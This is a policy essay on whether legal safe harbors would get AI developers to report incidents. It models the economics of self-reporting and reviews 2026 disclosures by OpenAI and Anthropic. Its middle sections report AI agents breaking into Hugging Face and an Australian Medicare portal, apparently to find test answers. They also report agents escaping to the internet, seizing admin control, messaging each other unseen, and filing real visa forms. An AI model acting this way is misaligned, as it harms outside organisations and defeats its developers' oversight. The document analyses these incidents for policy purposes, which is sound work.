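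| Option | Fine and any penalty | Damages | Lost business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Report without protection | 10 | 15 | 8 | 33 |
| Report with limited protection | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Stay silent, with a penalty for hiding | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Report with blanket immunity | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

On these figures, a regulator's leniency would not be enough to get organisations to report. Waiving the whole fine would still leave reporting at a cost of 23, compared with 12 for silence. Barring the report from court as well would lower the cost to 14. Reporting would cost less than silence only if the report were also kept confidential, which would lower the cost to 10.

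The university's position is also less bad than it first appears. It can expect 6 in damages whether the company makes a protected report or stays silent. An unprotected report would have brought it 9 more, but this company was never going to file one. The university does lose if the company is unusually honest and would have reported without protection. Some of the benefit of any safe harbor will go to such companies without making them more candid.

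A government could instead rely on inspection and punishment, as supporters of the rival view propose. With no protection at all, the penalty for hiding an incident would have to exceed 105, over ten times the fine for the incident itself, before silence cost more than 33. Alternatively, if inspectors and informants raised the chance of discovery above 55%, the company would report without any extra penalty. Both are possible, but either would require much more from the state than a penalty of 20 does.

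### Whether a discount encourages carelessness

A fair objection to blanket immunity is that a company with less to lose from an incident will do less to prevent one. If the company pays no fine or damages when it reports, an incident costs it only the 4 in lost business.

A safeguard that costs 1 and reduces the chance of an incident by ten percentage points is worth buying when an incident costs the company 12, because it saves an expected 1.2. When an incident costs 4, the safeguard saves an expected 0.4, so the company leaves it out.

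A government could try to make up for this loss of caution by attaching other conditions to immunity. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a policy report on harms from AI agents, describes immunity as a "carrot" that companies would receive in exchange for measures such as outside audits and published disclosures. The audits would then have to keep companies as careful as fear of liability did, which would depend on how good the auditors were.

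Limited protection, by contrast, leaves the company with as much reason to buy the safeguard as before. In the example, an incident costs the company 12 whether it stays silent under the old law or reports under the new one, so the safeguard saves 1.2 in both cases.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) proved a general version of this result in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose the authorities examine people with probability p and impose a sanction s on anyone they find to have caused harm. Someone who causes harm and says nothing expects to pay p × s. If people who report themselves instead pay a smaller sum, r, and face no further examination, they will report as long as r is no greater than p × s.

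Kaplow and Shavell set the sanction for people who report, r, equal to the expected sanction for people who stay silent, p × s, where p is the probability of being caught and s is the sanction if caught. Everyone who causes harm then reports it, since they expect to lose no more by reporting than by staying silent. The rule doesn't encourage anyone else to cause harm, because the expected sanction is unchanged. The authorities save the cost of investigating people who have reported. Kaplow and Shavell add that the result also holds for accidental harm, which matters here because few AI developers cause incidents deliberately.

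The discount for reporting is the difference between the two sanctions, or (1 − p) × s, so it should be large when discovery is unlikely. With a 20% chance of discovery, the person who reports should face a fifth of the full sanction. Limited protection in the example follows this rule for every kind of loss, since 2, 6 and 4 are a fifth of 10, 30 and 20 respectively.

The size of the reduction should also depend on timing. A suspect who confesses before the police have any evidence should get a large sentence reduction, while one who confesses when the police have nearly solved the case should get a small one. An AI developer that reports an incident the day before a newspaper publishes the story has given up very little, and the law should not reward it as if it had given up a lot.

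Keeping deterrence unchanged is attractive only if it was adequate to begin with. If the university's loss is 30, an expected cost of 12 gives the company too little reason to take care. A supporter of tougher enforcement could fairly say that the discount leaves deterrence too weak.

The law should raise the penalty for hiding incidents as well as lower the cost of reporting them. With a penalty of 90, a silent company would have a 20% chance of losing 150, an expected loss of 30. A company that reported could then pay up to 30, the full amount of the harm, and still have no reason to prefer silence. The heavier penalty therefore reduces the protection a government has to offer. An unprotected report costs 33, so the law would need to reduce that cost by only 3, compared with 21 before.

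Penalty discounts for self-reporting may be too small. Kaplow and Shavell observed that the reduction for admitting an offence was often modest even where punishment was far from certain, so offenders in that position act sensibly when they say nothing.

### Penalties that discourage looking

Raising penalties has a less obvious drawback. A company that investigates itself prevents some harm but also produces evidence of the harm that remains. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) identified this problem, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) illustrates it with a small calculation.

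Suppose five employees of a firm will break the law if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five. Without monitoring, the firm expects to pay one fine. If it monitors them, only three will break the law, but the firm's records raise the probability of detection to one in two. It then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Doubling the fine doubles the expected fines in both cases, so the firm still prefers not to monitor.

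This doesn't always happen. If monitoring had prevented four of the five offences, the firm would have expected to pay only half a fine and might well have thought monitoring worthwhile. The problem arises when monitoring reveals more than it prevents. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms might discourage them from monitoring their own people.

Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate misconduct by employees. The same difficulty could arise with an AI agent, though it is not an employee, because the developer controls the logs that would show what it did. Suppose that an internal investigation raises the chance of exposure from 20% to 40%, because it creates documents and witnesses. Silence would cost the company 24 after an investigation and 12 without one, so a company that intended to stay silent would be better off not investigating.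 Much the same reasoning led the breach lawyers to discourage written reports.

Limited protection does not quite solve this. A company that investigates and then reports pays 12 plus the investigators' bill, while one that never investigates still expects to pay 12. The penalty for hiding an incident does not help if it applies only to companies that knew about the incident, and it may even give companies another reason not to investigate.

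Arlen and Kraakman propose setting high penalties and reducing them for firms that monitor, investigate and report. A firm that does none of these things pays the most, whether or not it knew about the particular offence. They would still penalise firms that do all three, because firms that escaped all liability would bear too little of the cost of the harm they cause and would do too much of the harmful activity. An AI developer, for example, might run more risky tests than it would if it had to pay for any harm they caused.

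It is hard to decide how much monitoring is enough. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to struggle most where there is no standard monitoring technology, which is largely true for AI agents. But they also argue that a badly drafted duty to monitor would lead to some monitoring, whereas ordinary strict liability might lead to none. Lawmakers would have the same difficulty defining which companies are too careless to qualify for a safe harbor.

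### Inspecting companies that report nothing

The rival view depends on inspectors, so it matters how many inspections a reporting duty needs. Laube and Böhme (2015) tried to work this out for security breaches in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*. In their model, a firm that has discovered a breach can report it or stay silent. Reporting costs it q in lost reputation and paperwork. The authorities audit silent firms with probability a, and an audit always finds any breach. A firm caught hiding a breach bears the same cost q and also pays a sanction S.

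A silent firm therefore expects to lose a × (q + S), and it will report only if that loss is at least q. The lowest audit rate that can lead it to report is q / (q + S). Without audits, a firm that loses something by reporting will stay silent no matter how severe the sanction is.

If the sanction equals the cost of reporting, the authorities must audit half of all silent firms. Laube and Böhme applied this to Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012. A reporting duty covering all of them would require more than 40,000 audits.

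The formula also shows that protection and inspection can substitute for each other. If confidentiality and other protections reduced the cost of reporting to a quarter of the sanction, the necessary audit rate would fall from 50% to 20%, or 16,000 audits. A government could also reduce the number of audits needed by raising the sanction, but the higher sanction would also fall on firms that failed to notice a breach, because an auditor cannot tell them from firms that hid one. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss about a fifth of their breaches.

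In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) found that firms under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, whereas Arlen feared that firms would investigate too little. The difference seems to arise because a firm in Laube and Böhme's model pays the sanction for an unreported breach even if it didn't know about it, which gives it a strong reason to investigate, while in Arlen's model investigating makes the firm more likely to pay. A legislature can therefore encourage firms to investigate by refusing to accept ignorance as an excuse, but this would punish some honest firms.

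The German figure does not apply directly to AI, because there are so few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) that a government could inspect every one. But Laube and Böhme assume that audits never miss a breach, which is optimistic when auditors would have to search months of an AI agent's logs.

They are cautious about mandatory reporting, and think it makes sense where reporting costs firms little, one firm's breach endangers others, firms notice most of their breaches, and the authority turns reports into useful advice. They had no evidence that authorities are good at giving such advice, and called the laws questionable without it.

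Some firms also report late for reasons outside these models. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, finds that late reporting remains common despite deadlines in EU law. These are 72 hours for personal data breaches and 24 hours for an early warning from important organisations. One cause of delay is that investigators' technical findings do not fit easily into the legal form. Other firms may delay on purpose. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* reports critics' concern that prompt public disclosure reveals a weakness before the firm has repaired it, which gives the firm a motive to manipulate what it discloses. Reporting confidentially to an authority would reduce that motive, but it would not help a firm that cannot finish the form in time.

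### Where the rule breaks down

Kaplow and Shavell's rule requires the government to know how likely a silent company is to be found out. It usually doesn't, because nobody counts the incidents that stay hidden. If the true chance in the example were 10%, silence would cost the company only 6, still less than the 12 it would lose by making a protected report. If the chance were 40%, the expected fine for a silent company would be 4 (40% of 10), so charging it 2 for reporting would be too generous.

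The chance of being found out also differs between companies, and each knows more about its own circumstances than the regulator does. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason some people stay silent even under a sensible scheme. A single discount will tend to attract companies that expected to be found out anyway. A safe harbor may therefore miss the best-hidden incidents, which other developers are least likely to learn about in any other way.

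Private lawsuits are a different problem because the damages belong to the university, so the government can't forgive them as it can its own fines. Kaplow and Shavell's model concerns penalties that the government imposes, and Arlen and Kraakman also leave private claims aside. To reduce what the company expects to pay in damages, the law has to limit the university's claim or the evidence it can use. There is no formula for how much of a limit is fair, and a company may reasonably doubt a promise of protection that depends on how a court later interprets it.

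For very large harms, the rule is limited by what a company can pay. Suppose an incident caused $50 billion of harm and the developer had assets of $5 billion. With a 20% chance of discovery, silence would have an expected cost of at most $1 billion. Under the rule, a company that reported would pay $1 billion, or 2% of the harm, and the government would have to let it keep the other $4 billion. A government seems unlikely to do this. Kaplow and Shavell point out that when an offender can't pay a larger penalty, the threat of prison for people who fail to report can strengthen the incentive, and that the state rarely has to carry out the threat if it works.

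But a $50 billion disaster would be difficult to hide. A report of the near miss a year earlier would be more valuable, and the near miss is easier to keep quiet. Suppose the agent in the example had caused no damage, leaving no damages to pay, and the chance of discovery were 2%. The expected cost of silence would be $600,000. Reporting could cost more than that in lawyers and staff time, even without a fine. A voluntary system for near misses would therefore have to be almost free to use. The deterrence objection is much weaker here, because an expected loss of only $600,000 was not what made the company take care.

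All these calculations also treat the company as a single decision-maker. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers of publicly traded firms bear much of the cost of monitoring and do not directly bear the firm's liability. In the invented company, the manager who put off the fix might lose their job over the report, while discovery could be years away, when someone else would have to deal with it. A rule under which reporting saves the company $4 million may not persuade that manager to report.

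## What AI developers disclosed in 2026, and what followed

The second premise of the case for safe harbors is that organisations keep quiet largely because of the consequences they would face for a detailed report. There was little evidence to test this for AI developers until July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its agents had broken into another company's servers. Over the next three months, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic disclosed several more incidents, some quickly and some after long delays. The dates are fairly well documented, but the reasons for the delays mostly aren't.

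### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it believed the models had no internet access. Between 11 and 13 July the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

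Hugging Face discovered the attack first and published a notice on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its data were affected. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. Its staff investigated and on 20 July found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

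In the first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible and described what kind of test they were taking and roughly what they had reached. It called these findings preliminary. Updates a week later added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Neither the statement nor the updates mentioned earlier warnings.

In a technical report in late August, OpenAI gave a dated account of the previous two months. In late May, agents in training had reached the internet when they were not supposed to, and an internal team had noticed some of it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the same hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. The company shut down that copy of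 the service, added restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the company's admission that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

This is a fully detailed report, similar to the invented company's account of the muted alarm and the postponed fix. Other developers can use it because it explains which kinds of control failed together and recommends several independent controls for each purpose. It would also help a lawyer suing OpenAI, especially the entry for 27 June.

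So fear of exposure did not stop OpenAI from writing or publishing this report. But OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and the two companies held matching evidence. OpenAI could only choose how much to say. Within two days of its statement, Congressman Greg Casar was demanding mandatory disclosure of security incidents (The National, 2026).

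According to the report, the security firm CrowdStrike was among the experts "retained to assist counsel". Capital One used the same arrangement when it tried to keep its investigators' findings out of court. A franker, privileged document may exist alongside the public report. The public report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. One would expect that review to cover why the June run was allowed to continue.

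OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI models, to assess how its models had behaved. It said both would publish their own findings and the terms of their engagement. Outside findings matter because a company's account of its own failure is hard to trust without another to compare it with.

### The Australian Medicare portal

By then, another breach had already happened without OpenAI's knowledge. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions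 of agent runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September.

The email was fairly informative. It said that an OpenAI model had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file, but that the company had found no sign that the model reached patient records or personal information. OpenAI also offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But the email described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and OpenAI sent it to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody saw it for a day and a half. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

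Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations on 23 September. He said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response. The company called it "a new kind of cyber incident" and said the model was an internal one without the usual safeguards, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). In Xinhua's account of the apology, OpenAI does not explain the four weeks between recording the breach and sending the email.

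OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it discovered it, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. There could be an innocent explanation for the difference. Hugging Face was in the middle of an emergency, while the agent had visited the Medicare portal two months earlier and had apparently not come back. Still, OpenAI had said on 28 July that it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly, and it published its long report on Hugging Face during those four weeks.

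MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) records another late disclosure, a statement of 5 September about a breakout in the spring that led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany, which OpenAI had not reported. The company said it was reviewing how it reported such events and promised a framework within weeks. Five days later it emailed Services Australia. Attention to the German case may have hastened the email, or the email may already have been waiting to be sent, and the dates fit either explanation.

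### Anthropic's searches and the visa applications

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during hacking tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did and wrote. By late August, Meta had also said one of its models hacked a real system during testing.

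Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic said it had used a quicker search method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose soon. It found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and reported finding nothing else as serious.

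Anthropic was collecting the material to share with METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Under the agreement, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. The investigation was to last eight weeks, with an option to extend. By contrast, the breach lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed limited what investigators wrote down and whom they talked to. Either Anthropic was less worried about a lawsuit than those lawyers' clients, or it thought an outside check was worth the risk.

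In late September Anthropic discovered that its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's real website, one in May and 19 in August. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, says that the applications were incomplete and that the practice environments the agents were meant to use had failed to load. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. An official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

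The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force then less than a week old, called the activity "unauthorized and fraudulent". In a statement printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), it told all AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. It said that this was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delayed notification. The statement did not specify any consequences for companies that disobeyed. Until then, the administration's approach had been voluntary, at least in name.

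Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), late on 9 October. The paper sorts the behaviour into four categories, one of which is submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. The company did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, because it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked it not to.

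The task force had demanded full transparency to both the public and those affected, but some of the affected websites belonged to government agencies. If any of those agencies were among the organisations that asked for anonymity, one part of the government was demanding openness that another part didn't want, and the company could not satisfy both.

### Why the companies waited

The delays look quite different once the time before a company knew is separated from the time after.

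| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Told those affected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic's fourth hacking incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

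Most of the delay came before the companies knew about the incidents. Up to 54 of the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email passed before anyone at OpenAI recorded the breach. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed in the company's own files for about seven months. A promise of legal protection would not have led to immediate reports, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

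These cases don't show that fear of liability discourages companies from looking for problems, although Arlen's worry that it would is reasonable, and a supporter of safe harbors could raise it here. After July both companies searched enormous archives and published some of what they found. They had the same archives before then but apparently did not search them in this way. They may have been avoiding bad news, but it seems at least as likely that nobody had thought an agent would do these things, or that reading millions of transcripts was expensive and had no obvious purpose.

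The warning signs at OpenAI in May and June raise a different problem, because some of its staff knew about them. The report says that in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not understand that agents had been leaving messages for one another, or what this meant. Legal immunity would not have helped that information reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Other developers also did not hear about these events while they were still mostly near misses. OpenAI described them publicly only after a serious breach had prompted questions.

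Unfinished investigations explain some of what the companies left out at first. OpenAI's July statement had little detail partly because its staff had made the connection with Hugging Face only the day before. Disclosing quickly can also lead to errors, and Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July, had to correct the count six weeks later. Both companies sensibly gave a short early notice and a longer account afterwards. This explanation is weaker for the Medicare portal. OpenAI may have spent late August checking what the agent had taken, and its email did report the results of a review, but the company could still have sent two sentences in August and the rest later.

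It was also unclear whether any law required companies to report. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company is still testing, and American federal policy was voluntary until October. This uncertainty probably made it easier to delay, because companies faced no clear deadline. It does not explain silence well, since companies made most of these disclosures without a clear duty to do so and could have used the uncertainty as a reason to say nothing.

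Anthropic says it withholds detail to avoid helping attackers, which is a good reason not to describe a weakness in a government website publicly. OpenAI acted on similar grounds when it reported flaws to the maker of the affected software, and its report calls one of the other affected services only "Organization 1". But the same concern is a reason to tell the system's owner, who can't repair a weakness without knowing about it. Security therefore cannot justify the 29 days in which Services Australia heard nothing.

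There is little sign that competition stopped developers from disclosing incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon after OpenAI did, which fits Gal-Or and Ghose's prediction that one firm's sharing gives its rivals a reason to share. Alternatively, they may have expected an embarrassing admission to do less damage just after a competitor had made a worse one, or the Hugging Face breach may have prompted them to check their own records. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic worries about a race to the bottom between developers, but in the context of how fast they build models. Competition may well have affected how carefully they tested.

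Reputation is harder to dismiss as a motive for waiting. In August OpenAI was already dealing with Hugging Face and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. News that another agent had got into a government health portal would have been very unwelcome, but that isn't evidence that the company waited for this reason. But Services Australia seems to have learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's email, so a company that cared only about its image might have sent nothing, and quite possibly no one would have found out. The same is true of Anthropic's visa applications, which the State Department had not processed.

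These two cases are weak evidence against a strong version of the second premise, in which exposure reliably keeps companies silent. By September the chance of discovery was higher than it had been in the spring, because reporters were interested, governments were asking questions, and Anthropic had agreed to let METR read its transcripts. Under the earlier calculation, that would have given even an entirely selfish company more reason to report.

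The remaining possible reason is fear of liability, which none of the public explanations quoted here mentions. That omission is almost no evidence either way, because anyone suing a company could use such an admission against it. The circumstantial signs are mixed. OpenAI brought in outside counsel and had its experts work for those lawyers, as a company that expects a lawsuit would. The wording of its report's remark about hindsight also lets the company acknowledge a missed signal without admitting carelessness. But the report includes the passage about the on-call staff, which a lawyer worried mainly about a negligence claim would have wanted to remove.

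The 2026 cases give the second premise only weak support. Ignorance explains most of the elapsed time, and security explains some of the missing detail. Liability might explain part of the rest, chiefly OpenAI's four weeks of silence towards Australia, but so might embarrassment or an overloaded security team. Internal messages from those weeks would help distinguish these explanations.

### Whether candour was punished

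Even if fear of punishment did not cause these delays, companies will have noticed how governments treated those that came forward. The European Union's response involved both companies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) repeats this account and notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified it.

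The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been a response to the information they volunteered, although the sequence looks discouraging. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the office gained its enforcement powers. If the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to that round, other leading developers probably received similar questions whether or not they had disclosed anything. In that case, the two companies would not have been penalised for volunteering documents, though they received no visible reward for it.

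It is also fair for a regulator to ask for more when a first account lacks detail. The documents may have left out what the AI Office needed, and supporters of compulsory reporting would say this is why it needs the power to ask. But some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts testing out of the office's reach, and both companies' hacking incidents happened during testing. If those lawyers are right, the EU depends on companies to volunteer information about the incidents it most wants to understand.

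Anthropic's disclosure about its visa applications is the clearest case of a company reporting promptly and getting a hostile response. It reported the problem within about two weeks of discovering it. Anthropic described the incident as minor, and the State Department's description supports that. The company still received a public rebuke, in which the government used the word "fraudulent", and a demand for remediation to anyone harmed. A rival might conclude that it is better not to look for minor incidents, or at least not to report them to the White House.

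But the statement imposed no penalty. Its demand for disclosure applied to every AI company, so Anthropic was no worse off than competitors that had reported nothing. Some of the anger was about the underlying events, since false applications are likely to annoy a government even if the filer admits to them quickly. Showing that candour itself was punished would require knowing how the White House would have treated Anthropic if the State Department had found the applications first, and that treatment would surely have been harsher.

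A few weeks later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that governments might target it with investigations or with visa action against its staff. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the company linked this risk to its political engagement and its statements on AI policy. The warning was not about incident reports, but a company that thinks officials might treat it unfairly has an extra reason to hesitate before sending them a list of its own failures. A safe harbor that depended on an agency's goodwill would do little to reassure such a company.

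OpenAI's treatment in Australia suggests that companies face consequences for delayed disclosure. Albanese publicly complained, in part, about how long the company had taken. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI would send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee on AI. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. After OpenAI apologised, however, Albanese called it constructive and open in its dealings since the breach became public. Giving companies some credit for late candour encourages them to come forward eventually, but slightly weakens their incentive to do so early.

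The released messages show Australian government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The public learned of it 13 days after the email, and OpenAI was not responsible for all of that delay. A reporting system also depends on how the recipient handles reports, and some of the benefit of candid reporting is lost when news of a breached government portal goes to an inbox that staff check once a day.

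Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists a Hugging Face lawsuit among the troubles involving OpenAI's agents. The technical report could well help anyone suing over that breach, but the claim would not depend on it, because Hugging Face had evidence from its own servers and OpenAI had accepted on 21 July that its models were responsible, weeks before it published the damaging dates.

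Comparing early with late disclosers reveals little about whether speed affects the consequences. Anthropic disclosed the visa forms incident fairly quickly and received a sharp rebuke. OpenAI was slow to disclose the Medicare incident and also received one. It quickly disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, where it had little choice, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked it for collaborating. None of these consequences was a fine. The incidents also differed in seriousness, in who was affected and in which government responded, and any of these differences could matter more than how long the company waited.

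The evidence here also calls for caution because nearly all of it comes from two companies in one unusual summer. The cases are not independent, since the Hugging Face breach changed how everyone treated the later ones. Both companies also wrote much of the record themselves. In its first statement, for example, OpenAI admitted a serious failure but also recommended its models to people who defend computer systems.

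The most serious problem is that these cases all became public. The second premise is mainly about incidents that companies discover and successfully hide, which a list of disclosures cannot include. The public record would look the same whether or not ten other developers had found similar breaches in their transcripts in August and kept quiet on their lawyers' advice.

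## What a law can protect: the report, the facts or the conduct

Even if fear of exposure keeps some companies quiet, a safe harbor helps only if the law can remove enough of that exposure to change what they do. This is the third premise of the case for safe harbors. In the invented example of the AI company whose agent corrupted a university laboratory's measurements, a legislature could protect the company's detailed report, the facts in it, or the conduct it describes.

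If the law protects only the report, the university's lawyers can't obtain it or show it to a jury. They can still question the engineer who muted the alarm, and ask for the manager's emails and the agent's logs. If that evidence proves negligence, the company has to pay damages.

If the law protects the facts, then once the company has reported that staff muted the alarm, the university can't prove it, even with the engineer's own testimony. Legislatures avoid going this far because a company could shield every damaging fact by putting it in a report. The closest alternative is a ban on using a report as evidence or as a lead to other evidence. American prosecutors face such a ban when they force a witness to testify despite the constitutional right against self-incrimination. Under *Kastigar v. United States*, a 1972 Supreme Court ruling, they must then show that their evidence came from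 an independent source. Companies have no right against self-incrimination in American law, so the Constitution doesn't require Congress to offer them similar protection.

If the law protects the conduct, the company owes nothing, even if the university has a recording of the manager postponing the repair. Of the three protections, only this one is immunity. The main cyber reporting laws in the United States, Australia and Europe do not grant immunity for the failure that led to the report, although opponents of safe harbors often have immunity in mind.

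### The available instruments

Lawmakers have at least nine ways to limit what a report costs the organisation that files it.

| Instrument | What it does | Exposure it removes | Exposure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and exemption from public-records law | Stops the agency from publishing the report or releasing it on request | Journalists, customers and rivals reading the report | Lawsuits, fines and leaks |
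| No waiver of privilege | Lets a company give a privileged document to the agency and keep the privilege | Claimants obtaining the document because the company shared it | All of it, if the document was never privileged |
| Exclusion from court | Stops claimants from obtaining the report or using it as evidence | The company's own account proving the case | Proof from logs, emails and witnesses |
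| Bar on regulatory use | Stops agencies from basing a fine or order on the report | Fines that rest on the report | Fines that rest on other evidence, and private lawsuits |
| "No admission" clause | Provides that filing does not concede fault | The argument that filing proves fault | Everything the report contains |
| Reduced penalties | Lowers the fine for a company that reports itself | Part of the fine | The rest of the fine, and damages |
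| Affirmative defence | Defeats a claim if the company proves that it met stated conditions | Damages, if the proof succeeds | The cost and risk of proving it, and usually fines |
| Antitrust exemption | Lets competitors exchange specified information | Antitrust claims over the exchange | Every other kind of claim |
| Removal of identities | Shows recipients the failure without the company's name | Lost business and embarrassment | Recognition from the details |

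Reduced penalties and affirmative defences limit liability for the conduct, so they are partial forms of immunity. Ohio's law, for example, gives an affirmative defence to businesses with a recognised security programme. The other instruments protect the report or the act of sharing it.

The "no admission" clause is the easiest protection to grant and the weakest. The US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to report injuries, but under its rules a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused them. Such a clause would do little for the invented company, because the university's lawyers could argue carelessness from the sentence about the manager without relying on the fact that the company filed a report.

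None of the seven instruments that protect only the report or its sharing would be enough alone. In the earlier calculation, reporting cost the company $33 million through the fine, damages and lost business. Reducing all three would require at least a bar on regulators using the report, a rule excluding it from court, and confidentiality. Even together, these protections would not stop a journalist from publishing what an employee tells them, and an American exclusion rule does not bind a court in another country.

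### How much of a detailed report CISA 2015 covers

The best-known American law in this area is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, or CISA 2015. The year distinguishes it from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also called CISA. The act lets companies voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or with one another. An indicator is typically a piece of technical data about an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives the examples of a malicious website and a newly identified technique.

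The legal definitions are wider than these examples suggest. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" things like a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A vulnerability can lie in a "process, or procedure" as well as in hardware or software. A defensive measure is anything applied to a computer system that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability.

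Much of the invented company's report fits these definitions. The open update service is a vulnerability. The muted alarm probably is too, since a procedure that lets staff silence an alarm for eleven days could help an agent avoid detection. The agent's two earlier attempts show a method of defeating a control, and the corrupted measurements are harm from an incident. The closed route, the narrower alarm and the new check before every test are defensive measures.

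CISA 2015 covers a fair amount of the information about what failed, but much less about why nobody fixed it in time. The part about the manager fits the law poorly, because another developer can identify the open service without knowing that an engineer had warned about it or that the manager wanted to launch a product first. The company could argue that its slow approval of repairs was a defective procedure, and a court might agree, but a cautious lawyer would not count on it. The law also requires the company to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, which would usually include the names of the engineer and the manager.

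Information that does qualify also receives only narrow protection from lawsuits. The U.S. Code requires courts to dismiss any lawsuit against a private company "for the sharing or receipt" of an indicator. This would help if a customer sued the company for passing on data about the customer. But the university is suing over the intrusion, so its lawsuit would continue.

CISA 2015 has no clause that keeps indicators out of evidence or discovery. Under its closest provision, giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive any privilege. This does not protect an engineer's account that was never privileged, and the provision does not mention sharing with other companies. The Act also exempts indicators from public-records laws.

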